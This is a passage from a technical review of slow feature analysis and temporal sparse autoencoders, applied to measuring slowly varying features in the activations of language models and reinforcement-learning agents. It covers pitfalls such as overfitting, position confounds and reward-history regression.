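Comparing values more than one step apart also helps. Seabrook and Wiskott describe a variant, known in molecular dynamics as time-lagged independent component analysis, that maximises the autocorrelation at a longer lag. At lag 20, the noisy signal with v = 0.1 has an autocorrelation of 0.74 and the clean, faster signal only 0.12, so the noisy but slower signal again comes first. A signal that flips sign at every step has an autocorrelation of 1 at every even lag, so the lag should be odd, or the analyst should check several. Longer lags also make the estimates noisier. Another variant sums the autocorrelations at many lags with exponentially decreasing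 weights.

### No averaging over steps

SFA's output at step t depends only on x_t. Wiskott's project page, *Slow feature analysis*, gives this as a reason the method avoids low-pass filtering, "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness". SFA can only find slowness already present in the activations, for example because a recurrent network keeps a state from one step to the next or a transformer's attention combines information from many earlier tokens.

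The output therefore lacks the delay that averaging adds, and it uses no activations from later steps. But the weights are fitted to the whole data set, so a claim about timing is safer if the analyst fits the weights on some runs and measures timing on others.

These advantages disappear if each input vector contains values from several steps. Analysts often build such vectors when they have only one measurement per step, and SFA can then combine the neighbouring values into a filter.

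### Recovering a hidden parameter of a chaotic system

Wiskott's driving-force experiments tested whether SFA finds a slow quantity that nobody measured. One of the systems was the logistic map,

w_(t+1) = (3.6 + 0.4 g_t) w_t (1 - w_t),

where the driving force g_t drifts slowly between -1 and 1 and the output w_t jumps about chaotically. A step is one application of the map. A single value of w_t says almost nothing about g_t, but several successive values do, because they show which version of the map produced them. Wiskott therefore gave SFA vectors of three successive values, expanded to degree two. Over 6,000 steps, the slowest output had a correlation of 0.997 with the true driving force. For a second system, the tent map, SFA needed ten successive values and polynomials of degree three, and reached 0.96.

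Noise lowered these correlations gradually. Adding 10% noise to the tent map's output reduced the correlation from 0.96 to about 0.94, and 50% reduced it to 0.71. The logistic map was more sensitive, and its correlation fell from 0.997 to about 0.70 at 10% noise. Results for a third system, the Lorenz equations, were unreliable and depended heavily on the settings.

SFA also recovered driving forces that stayed constant for long periods and then jumped, but it can put such states in the wrong order. If a force takes the values -0.5, 0 and 0.5 and often jumps directly between the extremes, SFA may place the extremes next to each other, since this makes the common jumps smaller. If SFA orders an agent's task stages, the order may therefore reflect which stages tend to follow each other rather than a scale the network uses.

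SFA can have difficulty separating two driving forces with similar timescales. If two outputs have exactly the same delta value, any rotation of the pair is an equally good solution, so SFA may return two mixtures of the driving forces. To find a known quantity, it is better to regress it on the several slowest outputs together than to look for one output that matches it.

### Outputs slower than the hidden parameter

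In *How slow is slow?*, Konen and Koch repeated the logistic-map experiment with a driving force made of two sine waves, one about ten times slower than the other. They gave SFA windows of 19 successive values and varied the speed of both waves together. When the waves had periods of about 628 and 67 steps, the slowest output matched the complete driving force, with a correlation of 0.996. At periods of about 157 and 17 steps, it matched the slower wave alone, with a correlation of 0.997, so it varied more slowly than the complete driving force.

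The switch came when the faster wave had a period of about 37 steps. A window of 19 values spans about half that period, and two estimates half a cycle apart cancel when added, so SFA may have used the window as a filter. Filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because the switch came at lower speeds when the map was less chaotic. Konen and Koch suggest that a chaotic system can lose the trace of a very slow influence before that influence has changed noticeably. Longer windows also favoured the slower wave.

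The outputs after the first were misleading too. Once SFA had returned the slow wave, the next few outputs were often about as slow, and the fast wave appeared only around the fifth or tenth output. Theory gives a reason to expect this, because a flexible enough family of functions can include nonlinear functions of one slow source that are uncorrelated with it and still slower than everything else. Finding several slow outputs is therefore weak evidence that there is more than one slow source.

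Linear SFA on single activation vectors can also return something slower than any quantity the network stores. Suppose the agent's activations contain two EMAs of its rewards, with a = 0.05 and a = 0.01, and rewards arrive independently at a constant average rate. The averages have delta values of 0.10 and 0.02. A new reward raises the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.01, so subtracting a fifth of the faster average from the slower one cancels the immediate jump. SFA returns almost exactly this combination, whose delta value is about 0.0005, about 40 times smaller than that of the slower average. It correlates with the slower average at 0.91, so an analyst could easily mistake it for a reward average with an even longer memory. But if each stored average contains noise with 1% of its variance, the slower average alone has a smaller delta value than this combination.

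### The link to the successor representation

In reinforcement learning, the successor representation describes each state of an environment by the states that tend to follow it. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that an agent following its current policy moves from one state to another in a step. The successor representation is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + ... = (I - γP)⁻¹,

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count less. Entry (i, j) of M is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i. Multiplying M by the expected reward in each state gives the value of each state, but M itself contains no information about reward.

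Seabrook and Wiskott applied SFA to vectors with one entry per state, equal to 1 for the agent's current state and 0 for all others. If the run is very long and the agent's movements are statistically the same forwards and backwards, the SFA weight vectors are the eigenvectors of P. The eigenvalue of each weight vector is the autocorrelation c of its output at lag 1. The same vectors are eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues 1/(1 - γc), so the slowest outputs are also the leading components of the successor representation.

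A system with two states and a 2.5% chance of switching at each step illustrates this. Its P has eigenvalues of 1 for the constant output and 0.95 for the contrast between the states. The contrast has a delta value of 2(1 - 0.95) = 0.10, as in the earlier table of simple signals. With γ = 0.9, its eigenvalue in M is 1/(1 - 0.855), or about 6.9.

Seabrook and Wiskott also simulated a random walk of a million steps on a grid of 15 by 10 squares. The SFA outputs were cosine waves across the grid. The slowest output followed half a cosine cycle along the long side and had an autocorrelation of 0.99. If the agent instead tends to circulate in one direction, SFA averages the forward and backward transitions and loses the direction of travel. SFA then no longer matches M exactly, but corresponds to a version of M that averages future and past visits.

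In an agent that moves through space, the slowest components may therefore represent the layout of the environment and be unrelated to reward. A component that resembles an eigenvector of M is also not good evidence that the network learned to predict future states, because SFA extracts the same pattern from a record of the agent's positions alone.

The features SFA extracts depend on behaviour as well as on the network. Seabrook and Wiskott discuss an earlier model in which SFA learned from the visual input of a simulated rat. Location signals vary faster, and so have higher delta values, when the rat runs faster or the room is smaller. Head-direction signals vary faster when the rat turns faster. SFA can therefore extract location for an animal that turns often and head direction for one that runs fast and turns slowly.

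### More dimensions than steps

Little published work applies SFA directly to the activations of language models or trained agents. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) uses SFA in speech recognition. Luo and colleagues, among others, have developed the closest methods for language models, which learn dictionaries with slow features. Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, has a similar name but separates predictable from new information rather than minimising the delta value. The main difficulties in applying SFA to activations follow from its mathematics.

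The most serious problem with SFA is overfitting. An activation vector may have 4,096 dimensions, while a run may last only 2,000 steps. Unless the vectors have special structure, a weighted sum of T - 1 or more dimensions, plus a constant, can produce any sequence of values over a run of T steps. SFA then returns the slowest sequence that satisfies its constraints, regardless of what the activations contain.

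Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, worked out what that sequence is. For a run of length T, the optimal outputs are

y_j(t) = √2 cos(jπt/T), for j = 1, 2, 3, ...

The slowest signal over a run of T steps is half a cosine cycle, which rises or falls throughout the run. The next slowest completes one cycle, and the third completes one and a half. The half cosine has a lower delta value than a straight line, about π²/T² compared with 12/T², because it changes fastest near zero, where the signal contributes least to its variance, and levels off at the extremes, where it contributes most. With 1,000 steps, the half cosine's delta value is about 0.00001.

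Such an output can be a smooth curve even if the input was pure noise, and an analyst could mistake it for growing confidence or progress through a task. A series of outputs with half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles is a warning sign of this.

Overfitting begins well before the number of dimensions reaches the number of time steps. Suppose all d dimensions contain independent white noise over T steps, and let q = d/T. When d and T are large, the slowest output has, by random matrix theory, an autocorrelation of about √(q(2 - q)) in the data used to fit it. The table shows the effect for 4,096 dimensions. On new data, each of these outputs would have a delta value of about 2.

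| Steps | Dimensions per step, q | Apparent autocorrelation | Apparent delta value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.72 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 4,551 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |

With 4,551 steps, noise looks slower than a real signal with an autocorrelation of 0.99. Keeping the apparent autocorrelation of noise below 0.1 would take about 820,000 steps. Real activations need even more, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and provide less independent information. Wiskott's tent-map experiment used 285 functions and 6,000 steps, so noise was much less likely to look like a slow signal.

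### Directions with almost no variance

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so a component with a millionth of the largest one's variance grows a thousandfold relative to it. This lets SFA find slow signals that principal component analysis misses, but it also amplifies rounding errors and other noise. If the noise is fast and there are many steps, it gets a large delta value and SFA discards it. With few steps, the noise adds dimensions in which SFA can overfit.

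The calculation can fail if some directions have no variance. Konen tested a widely used SFA program that solved the generalised eigenvalue problem directly. On windows of eight values from a logistic map, expanded to 44 functions, the covariance matrix did not have full rank. The program's "slowest" output had a variance of about 0.0000001 instead of 1 and changed as fast as a sine wave with 388 cycles, whereas the true driving force had about 12. In another test, the program failed when only one of 65 directions had no variance.

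Konen solved this problem by whitening first and dropping every component whose variance was less than a ten-millionth of the largest. The outputs were then correct, and cut-offs between a millionth and a trillionth gave almost the same results. Konen thought the problem unlikely in natural, noisy data, but it is common with activations because the covariance matrix can't have full rank when a data set has no more steps than dimensions.

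A cut-off at rounding error prevents numerical failure but does little to prevent overfitting. To reduce overfitting, an analyst can keep only the few hundred largest principal components, but this may discard a slow signal with low variance. A gentler option is to treat every dimension as if it contained extra white noise of variance σ², which penalises outputs that depend on large weights. Averaged over many time steps, this noise would add σ² to each diagonal entry of C and 2σ² to each diagonal entry of C'.

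Both additions are necessary. Ridge regression adds a constant only to C, but doing the same here makes low-variance noise appear slow, which is the opposite of the intended effect. For example, if a direction contains only white noise with a variance of 0.000001 and σ² = 0.01, adding σ² to C alone gives the direction an apparent delta value of 0.000002/0.010001, or about 0.0002. This would rank it ahead of the slow signal in the two-activation example. Adding 2σ² to C' as well brings the value back to 2.

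### Run boundaries and held-out runs

Pooling many runs supplies more steps, but the differences in C' should come only from pairs of steps within the same run, because the last step of one run and the first step of the next are not neighbours in time. Otherwise each boundary counts as a real change. With runs of 30 steps, the boundaries would add about 0.07 to the delta value of a signal that is unrelated across runs. That is more than three times the delta value of 0.02 that a signal with an autocorrelation of 0.99 has within runs.

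If the boundaries are left out, a function that is constant within each run but differs between runs has a delta value of exactly 0. With R runs, there can be up to R - 1 such outputs, and if the activations carry enough information to tell the runs apart, these outputs come before any quantity that changes within a run. Including the boundaries doesn't solve this, because in 100 runs of 300 steps each, such a signal would still have a delta value of only about 0.007. To find slow change within runs, the analyst should first subtract each run's mean from its activations.

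The slowest possible outputs are then half-cosines within runs. When all runs have the same length, a half-cosine in only one run is exactly as slow as one that repeats in every run. The repeating version is more likely in practice, because a single direction that carries token position or elapsed time is enough to produce something close to it. Wiskott found a similar division in a visual model trained on several moving patterns. Some outputs differed between patterns, while another was nearly the same for all and indicated only a pattern's location.

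The main check on overfitting is to fit SFA on some runs and apply it to others. The means, whitening and weights must all come from the fitting runs, except that if each run is centred on its own mean, the held-out runs use their own means too. The split should be between whole runs, since neighbouring steps of one run are too similar to be separate tests. An output's variance will no longer be exactly 1 on the held-out runs, so its mean squared change has to be divided by its actual variance. The delta value of an output fitted to white noise will then rise to near 2, while that of a real slow component will stay close to its value on the fitting runs. The held-out delta value can also guide the choice of σ² or the number of principal components, as long as a third set of runs is kept for the final measurement. A direction that carries token position will also pass this check, because it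 behaves the same way in every run.

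## Slow features in language models: measurements and learned dictionaries

Researchers who study language models have mostly measured slowness directly or trained dictionaries that separate slow features from fast ones, rather than using SFA. In all of this work, one time step is one token.

### How slow the activations are

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of every layer in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 texts, they compared the activation at the last token with the activation k tokens earlier. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation decayed within a few tokens. Deeper layers had a larger autocorrelation at every lag, and the deepest had a flat tail that spanned the whole context.

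That tail is the plateau mentioned earlier, which reflects whatever stays constant within a text. Without the tail, the autocorrelation summed over all lags grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off. The deepest layers therefore look slowest mainly because they carry more information that stays constant within a text.

To find out what persists, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

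f_t = σ(W_enc x_t + b_enc),

x̂_t = W_dec f_t + b_dec.

The vector f_t has thousands of entries, called features, and σ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training makes the squared error ‖x_t - x̂_t‖² small while limiting how many features are active at once.

Cagnetta and Acevedo counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. For the 1,000 most active features per layer in Gemma 2 2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the average run stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the growth doesn't come simply from features being active more often. Across the model's 26 layers, average run length correlated at 0.94 with the summed autocorrelation that remained after subtracting each text's mean.

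These runs are very short for anything like a topic, partly because an SAE discards weak activations, so a feature can drop out for one token and return at the next. Bridging such gaps lengthened the average run by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer. Even then, fewer than 1% of the features in any layer had runs averaging more than 25 tokens.

### Where the autocorrelation comes from

A correlation across layers can't show that persistent variables produce the autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences whose latent variables they knew. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. Rules then replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which gives 32 tokens after five rounds. A symbol one level above the tokens produces two of them, and symbols at successively higher levels produce four, eight, 16 and 32.

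If the network encodes a symbol for as long as the symbol governs the text, the autocorrelation should fall in steps where these spans end. With lags counted back from the second-to-last token, the steps should come between lags 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 7 and 8. The measured curve followed this pattern. In layer 4, it fell by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

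Cagnetta and Acevedo also fitted each activation as a sum of contributions from the 63 symbols in the tree, including the tokens, plus a remainder that no such sum can capture. The fitted contributions accounted for about 55% to 95% of layer 4's autocorrelation at lags 1 to 7. Most of this came from the same symbol being encoded at both positions, which alone accounted for 52–66% at lags 1 to 3 and 86–95% at lags 4 to 7. These numbers come from one grammar and one training run. The last layer differed because it had mostly dropped the persistent symbols and encoded what would come next.

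The same network also looked slow before training. Its attention layers spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so every activation contained a similar average of the context. This made the autocorrelation flat across all lags, at a level that rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Training removed this flat autocorrelation, and the steps then appeared one by one as the network learned each level of the tree. Slowness alone is therefore weak evidence that a transformer has learned to represent something slow, and an untrained copy is a useful baseline.

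Cagnetta and Acevedo tested the role of persistent features in the pretrained models by removing them. In long runs of a feature, they deleted the activations' component along its direction at every token except the last, then recomputed the autocorrelation, which measures how similar the earlier activations are to the last one. Removing one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the texts. Removing all active features lowered it by 44% to 68%. Removing a control feature, which was active at the start of the run but did not persist, lowered it by at most 0.7%.

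The control was weaker than it should have been, because in Gemma 2 9B the control feature made up a median of 0.29% of the activation's squared length, against 1.2% for the persistent one. The result also follows partly from how a dot product works, since a direction contributes only if both activations have a component along it. The experiment identifies which features account for the autocorrelation, but it doesn't test whether the model uses them.

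### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues measured how activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B change with position in the text. They estimated the number of dimensions in use at each position by taking activations from many texts, scaling each to length 1 and computing

d_t = 1 / (average of (x_t · x'_t)² over pairs of different texts).

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average squared dot product is 1/k, so d_t equals k. The estimate rose steadily with position, but shuffling positions within each text made it nearly constant. Later tokens therefore seem to carry more information that differs between texts. However, the formula does not subtract the mean activation, so a component common to all texts would also raise the estimate if it faded with position.

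The autocorrelation, measured at lags of 5 to 20 tokens, also changed with position, so a single timescale for a whole run is only an average over positions.

They also measured how much of an activation's variance lies in the span of the preceding activations, meaning the part that some weighted sum of them can reproduce. With a context of 500 tokens, the share was as high as 80%. This overstates how predictable activations are, because the weights are fitted to the activation that the sum has to reproduce. Even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance on average, since activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions. Five hundred activations from an unrelated text would probably capture much more, because different texts share many high-variance directions.

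### Slow features in ordinary dictionaries

An ordinary SAE processes each token separately, and its loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the training tokens leaves the loss unchanged. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming features at different tokens are independent. The assumption is wrong for language, but it doesn't prevent an SAE from learning features that persist across tokens.

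Luo and colleagues tested for such features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by comparing natural documents with a control made by joining sentences from different documents. The control preserves continuity within each sentence but not across the document. After a feature fired, the activation's component along the feature's direction faded more slowly in natural documents than in the control, so some of the persistence depends on the document as a whole.

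In a second test, they added features from k tokens earlier to the SAE's reconstruction of the current activation:

x̂_t + W_dec (w ⊙ f_(t-k)).

Here w holds one fitted weight per feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The earlier features reduced the error on held-out text, but the reduction shrank as k grew. At a lag of one token, most of the weights were positive. The improvement disappeared when the earlier features came from shuffled documents. An ordinary SAE therefore leaves out some information that its earlier features could supply.

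### Temporal SAEs: agreement between neighbours

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which should stay similar from one token to the next. Let z_t be the values of these features at token t. The loss has three parts:

L = ‖x_t - W_high z_t - b‖² + ‖x_t - x̂_t‖² + α L_contr.

The first part makes the high-level features reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone. The second applies to the whole dictionary, so the other 80% learn whatever the high-level features leave out. The third part is a contrastive loss. For a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, one half of it is

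-average over i of ln [exp s(z_t^i, z_(t-1)^i) / Σ_j exp s(z_t^i, z_(t-1)^j)],

where s is cosine similarity and i and j number the pairs. The other half swaps the roles of t and t - 1.

The contrastive loss is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of the other tokens in the batch. If the features were constant, every similarity would be 1 and this half of the loss would be ln N, which is 6.91 for a batch of 1,000. If each token matched its own predecessor exactly and shared no active features with the others, it would be 5.91. The loss is therefore lower when neighbouring tokens share features that distinguish them from other pairs.

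The experiments used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 20 were active per token. The two baselines were a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest feature values across a batch, and a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same 20–80 split as the Temporal SAE but no contrastive loss. In Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% and 75% for the baselines.

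The paper measures smoothness as a feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself, so smaller values mean smoother features. In Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE's high-level features scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the corresponding group in the Matryoshka SAE. Its remaining features scored 0.15, against 0.12 for the Matryoshka SAE's. Over the whole dictionary, the Temporal SAE scored 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The contrastive loss thus separated features into a smoother and a rougher group without making the dictionary smoother overall.

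Probes then used the features to identify the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than the baselines on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. In Pythia-160M, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain squared difference between neighbours lowered accuracy by 7 points for subject and 10 points for question. Pairing each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy for question by 11 points and lowered it for part of speech by 10.

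Subject and question are constant within each exam question, so these probes mostly measure differences between texts. A better test of slow change is a sequence made by joining unrelated passages. In such a sequence, the most active features switched at the joins and were fairly steady in between, though some stayed active in later passages unrelated to them.

### Temporal Feature Analysis: predictable and new

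Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis to split each activation into a part related to the context and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t.

Both parts use the same dictionary D. An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p,t as a weighted average of codes for the earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then processes what remains:

z_n,t = σ(Dᵀ(x_t - D z_p,t)).

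The training loss is

average over t of ‖x_t - D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λ R(z_n,t),

where R penalises active features in the new code. The predictable code has no such penalty, so any number of its features can be active.

"Predictable" is a loose term here, because the attention layer uses the current activation x_t to decide which earlier tokens to average. The predictable component is the part of x_t that can be approximated from earlier tokens once x_t is known, which is more than could be predicted from the past alone.

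On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 66%. A constant vector can be long and explain no variance, so some of the predictable part is probably an offset that all tokens share.

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the predictable part is slow by using a Fourier transform to split the activations for short stories into slow and fast halves of about equal energy. They compared each code with both halves, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1.

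| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The cut-off corresponds to a period of roughly 20 tokens, so "slow" here means on the scale of a sentence or longer.

In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. New codes and ordinary SAE features showed little similarity in either case. However, tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, so any code that drifts gradually along it would give the same result. Comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart, within events and across their boundaries, would separate the two explanations. Clustering the codes produced groups of tokens that matched the events, which is better evidence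 than the average similarities.

The most demanding test used a 3-by-3 grid with a common word at each point. The model's input was a 500-token random walk on the grid, from which neighbouring words could be inferred. The predictable code reproduced the grid's layout, while the other codes did so only partly. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the code at the final token with the code for another point. With the predictable code, this shifted the model's next-word predictions to the new point's neighbours for four of the nine points.

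The method worked best in the middle layers. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the network, the new part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed for choosing the next token. The last layer of Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial-language model behaved similarly.

### Persistent SAEs: a learned timescale for each feature

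In the Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, nobody decides in advance which features are slow. The encoder computes sparse activations a_t from the current token, and each feature j then keeps an exponential moving average of its own activations:

h_j,t = λ_j h_j,(t-1) + (1 - λ_j) a_j,t,

x̂_t = W_dec h_t + b_dec.

Training adjusts λ_j along with the other parameters, up to a limit of 0.999, which corresponds to a half-life of 693 tokens. A feature with λ_j near 0 follows the current token. The limit on active features applies to a_t and not to h_t, so a feature whose average persists can help reconstruct later tokens without taking up any of those tokens' roughly 20 active features. This favors a longer timescale wherever the same direction stays useful.

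Most features were fast, with a small number of slow ones. Luo and colleagues classed the 1% of features with the largest λ_j as slow and the half with the smallest as fast. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B, with the Temporal SAE's two groups in the slow and fast columns. Smaller values again mean smoother features.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Smoothness, all features | Smoothness, slow group | Smoothness, fast group |
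|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 0.14 | | |
| Matryoshka | 72% | 0.15 | | |
| Temporal SAE | 70% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The value of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because h_t is the output of a low-pass filter and would be smooth even if a_t were noise. In a fairer test, Luo and colleagues sorted features into five groups by λ_j and measured their persistence in the language model's unfiltered activations. Groups with larger λ_j were more persistent in both models, so the learned timescales reflect something in the network. The same measure did not clearly separate the Temporal SAE's two groups. In Pythia-160M, the high-level group of the Temporal SAE that Luo and colleagues trained was rougher than the other group (0.18 against 0.11), whereas *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the high-level group was smoother (0.09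 against 0.17).

A language model described fast features more accurately than slow ones (0.89 versus 0.79 in Gemma-2-2B) when given the texts that activated them most. Fast features fired more often than expected on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions. *FourierSampler* found a similar division when it sorted tokens by frequency.

Luo and colleagues also joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject at each token. Probes using the features with the largest λ_j, chosen without labels, did almost as well as probes using features chosen with labels. Probes did much worse with the fastest features, random features, or features from the other dictionaries. In the monitoring case study mentioned at the start, slow features also influenced the monitor's judgement.

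Averaging may explain part of the advantage in the subject test, since it removes noise from any label that lasts for many tokens, and the rival dictionaries did not average. The natural comparison is an ordinary SAE with an EMA added after training, which Luo and colleagues tried with both fixed and learned coefficients. They concluded that the Persistent SAE's advantage comes from learning the features and their timescales together. They draw this conclusion when discussing reconstruction, so it is less clear how much of the gain on subjects would remain in the same comparison.

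They also compared their method, the Persistent SAE, with Temporal Feature Analysis. At the same dictionary size, the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE adds one parameter per feature. The Persistent SAE reconstructed activations more accurately with an equivalent budget.

### Three meanings of slow

A Temporal SAE favors features that are similar to those of the previous token, Temporal Feature Analysis extracts what can be approximated from earlier tokens, and a Persistent SAE keeps what is useful to carry forward. The table shows how each criterion would treat some simple quantities, judging from the losses.

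| Quantity | Similar to its neighbours | Predictable from context | Useful to carry forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column in a table that alternates names and prices | No | Yes | No |
| State that switches every 40 tokens or so | Yes | Yes, except at a switch | Yes, with a delay after each switch |
| Token position | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a delay |

The alternating column separates predictability from the other two criteria, and the grid experiment is a similar case in real activations. The grid's layout stays fixed during a walk, but the current point changes with every word, and the predictable code carried both. Temporal Feature Analysis is therefore the wrong choice for an analyst who wants only slow quantities, though a low-pass filter on the predictable code would remove most of the faster ones.

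The Persistent SAE has the most trouble with the abrupt switch, because an EMA spreads a jump over many tokens. The unaveraged activations a_t are better for finding when a change happened.

For the agent with irregular rewards, the recent reward rate would meet all three criteria if each action were one step. But if the agent is a language model that writes 50 tokens per action, a Temporal SAE compares tokens within the same action, where the reward rate hardly ever changes. It would then treat the reward rate much like any other detail that stays fixed while the agent writes, such as its chosen action.

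### Looking a fact up instead of holding it

A transformer may not need to keep a slowly changing fact in its activations. Attention lets the model use what it computed at earlier tokens, so it can leave a fact where the text stated it and retrieve it when a later token requires it. If a story mentions that a key is in the red box, the key's location might be absent from the activations for hundreds of tokens and reappear only when someone in the story looks for the key. The fact would then show up as a few brief spikes in the activations, rather than as the slow component that a search for slow features is designed to find.

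Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models tracked the changing states of entities in a text. A model could do this either by updating a stored state at every token or by searching the context when asked, so good performance doesn't show which strategy it uses.

Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language provides an example that looks like retrieval. To predict the last token as well as possible, the network needs information from the first 16 tokens, the first half of the sentence, which a single symbol in the tree summarises. The best achievable loss on the last token is 0.201 nats without this half and 0.156 with it, and the trained network reached 0.156. Yet at the position where the network makes this prediction, the layer-4 activations contained no detectable trace of the symbol. Layer-4 activations at several positions around the middle of the sentence did contain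 it, and the fifth layer's attention could have fetched it from there. The example doesn't prove retrieval, because the fitted sum would miss a symbol encoded only in combination with others.

Other results suggest that models hold slow information in their activations rather than looking it up. In unfiltered activations, the component along a feature's direction lasted longer in natural documents than in shuffled ones, so the information was present at later tokens. Features in the Temporal SAE also stayed active after the text moved to an unrelated passage, where the model had little reason to look up the old topic. In the grid experiment, editing the activation at one token was sometimes enough to change the prediction. Models therefore seem to hold some slow information and retrieve some of it, and the balance probably depends on how often the information helps predict later tokens. For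 example, a topic helps predict almost every word, but the location of a key matters only occasionally.

The objection is especially important for Persistent SAEs. Their average h_t exists only in the analyst's dictionary, and the language model never receives it. If a feature fires once and its average stays high for 100 tokens, a probe on h_t can recover the information throughout, even if the model's own activations lost it after the first token. To show that the model holds information at a given token, an analyst has to find it in x_t or in the unaveraged a_t.

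Changing the sampling step can also help. A language-model agent that keeps a record of rewards in its context might compute the recent reward rate only when it chooses an action. The reward rate would then appear and vanish from token to token, but it would form a slow series again if sampled once per action, at the token where the agent decides. A recurrent network that receives only the current observation has to carry any such estimate in its state.

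### Controls for position

Token position is an alternative explanation for any slow feature, and the four papers control for it to different degrees. Cagnetta and Acevedo control for it most directly, by subtracting the average activation at each position across texts before computing autocorrelations. This removes any effect of position that is the same in every text, but not effects that vary between texts, such as how quickly a story approaches its end.

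When Lubana and colleagues measured how much of an activation can be reproduced from its context, they subtracted the mean across texts at the target position. But their autocorrelation measure is a plain cosine similarity, so a component that all texts share at a position could contribute to it. Their predictable code also varies closely with position. A two-dimensional map of these codes from 1,000 conversations separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and ran smoothly from early to late tokens.

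The main experiments in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* do not control for position, and the loss rewards features that encode it. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same position, while other pairs in a shuffled batch usually come from different positions in their texts, so position helps match a token to its predecessor. The paper does attribute one result to length. In a data set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, features for formal language, quotations and transition words were more active in the rejected answers, which averaged 49 tokens, compared with 38 for the preferred ones.

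Luo and colleagues' shuffled documents are a partial control because they have the same token positions as the natural ones. Position alone would make features persist equally in both, so position can't explain the difference in persistence.

This doesn't cover the averages in the Persistent SAE, which restart from zero at the beginning of every 256-token training sequence. Any EMA that starts from zero climbs even when the activation is constant. With λ_j = 0.999, the average reaches only 23% of its final level by the end of the sequence, so the slowest averages can encode position even if the activations do not. The usual correction for the restart removes this climb, but not any position signal already in a_t.

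## Regression on exponentially weighted reward histories

Slow feature analysis and the temporal dictionaries need no description of their target, so the analyst has to identify each slow component afterwards. When the target is the recent reward rate, the analyst can instead compute it from the environment's log, which contains every reward the agent received, and test whether the activations follow it. One step here is one action, or one trial in experiments on animals.

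### From a learning rule to a running average

The usual formula for the reward rate comes from the Rescorla-Wagner model of how animals learn to expect reward. The learner holds an expectation V_t, receives the reward R_t, and corrects the expectation by a fraction of its error:

V_(t+1) = V_t + a (R_t - V_t).

The difference R_t - V_t is the reward prediction error, and a, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Collecting the terms in V_t gives

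V_(t+1) = (1 - a) V_t + a R_t,

which is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the rewards. If the agent expects 0.10 units per action and a = 0.05, a reward of one unit raises the expectation to 0.145, and an unrewarded action then lowers it to 0.138.

The learning rate a sets the timescale. The half-life is 13.5 steps for a = 0.05, 6.6 for a = 0.1 and 3.1 for a = 0.2.

V_t contains only the rewards before step t. An activation recorded before the agent acts should therefore be paired with V_t, and one recorded after the reward arrives with V_(t+1). Mixing up the two averages matters most at high learning rates, because the latest reward accounts for a fraction a(2 - a) of the average's variance, or 36% at a learning rate of a = 0.2.

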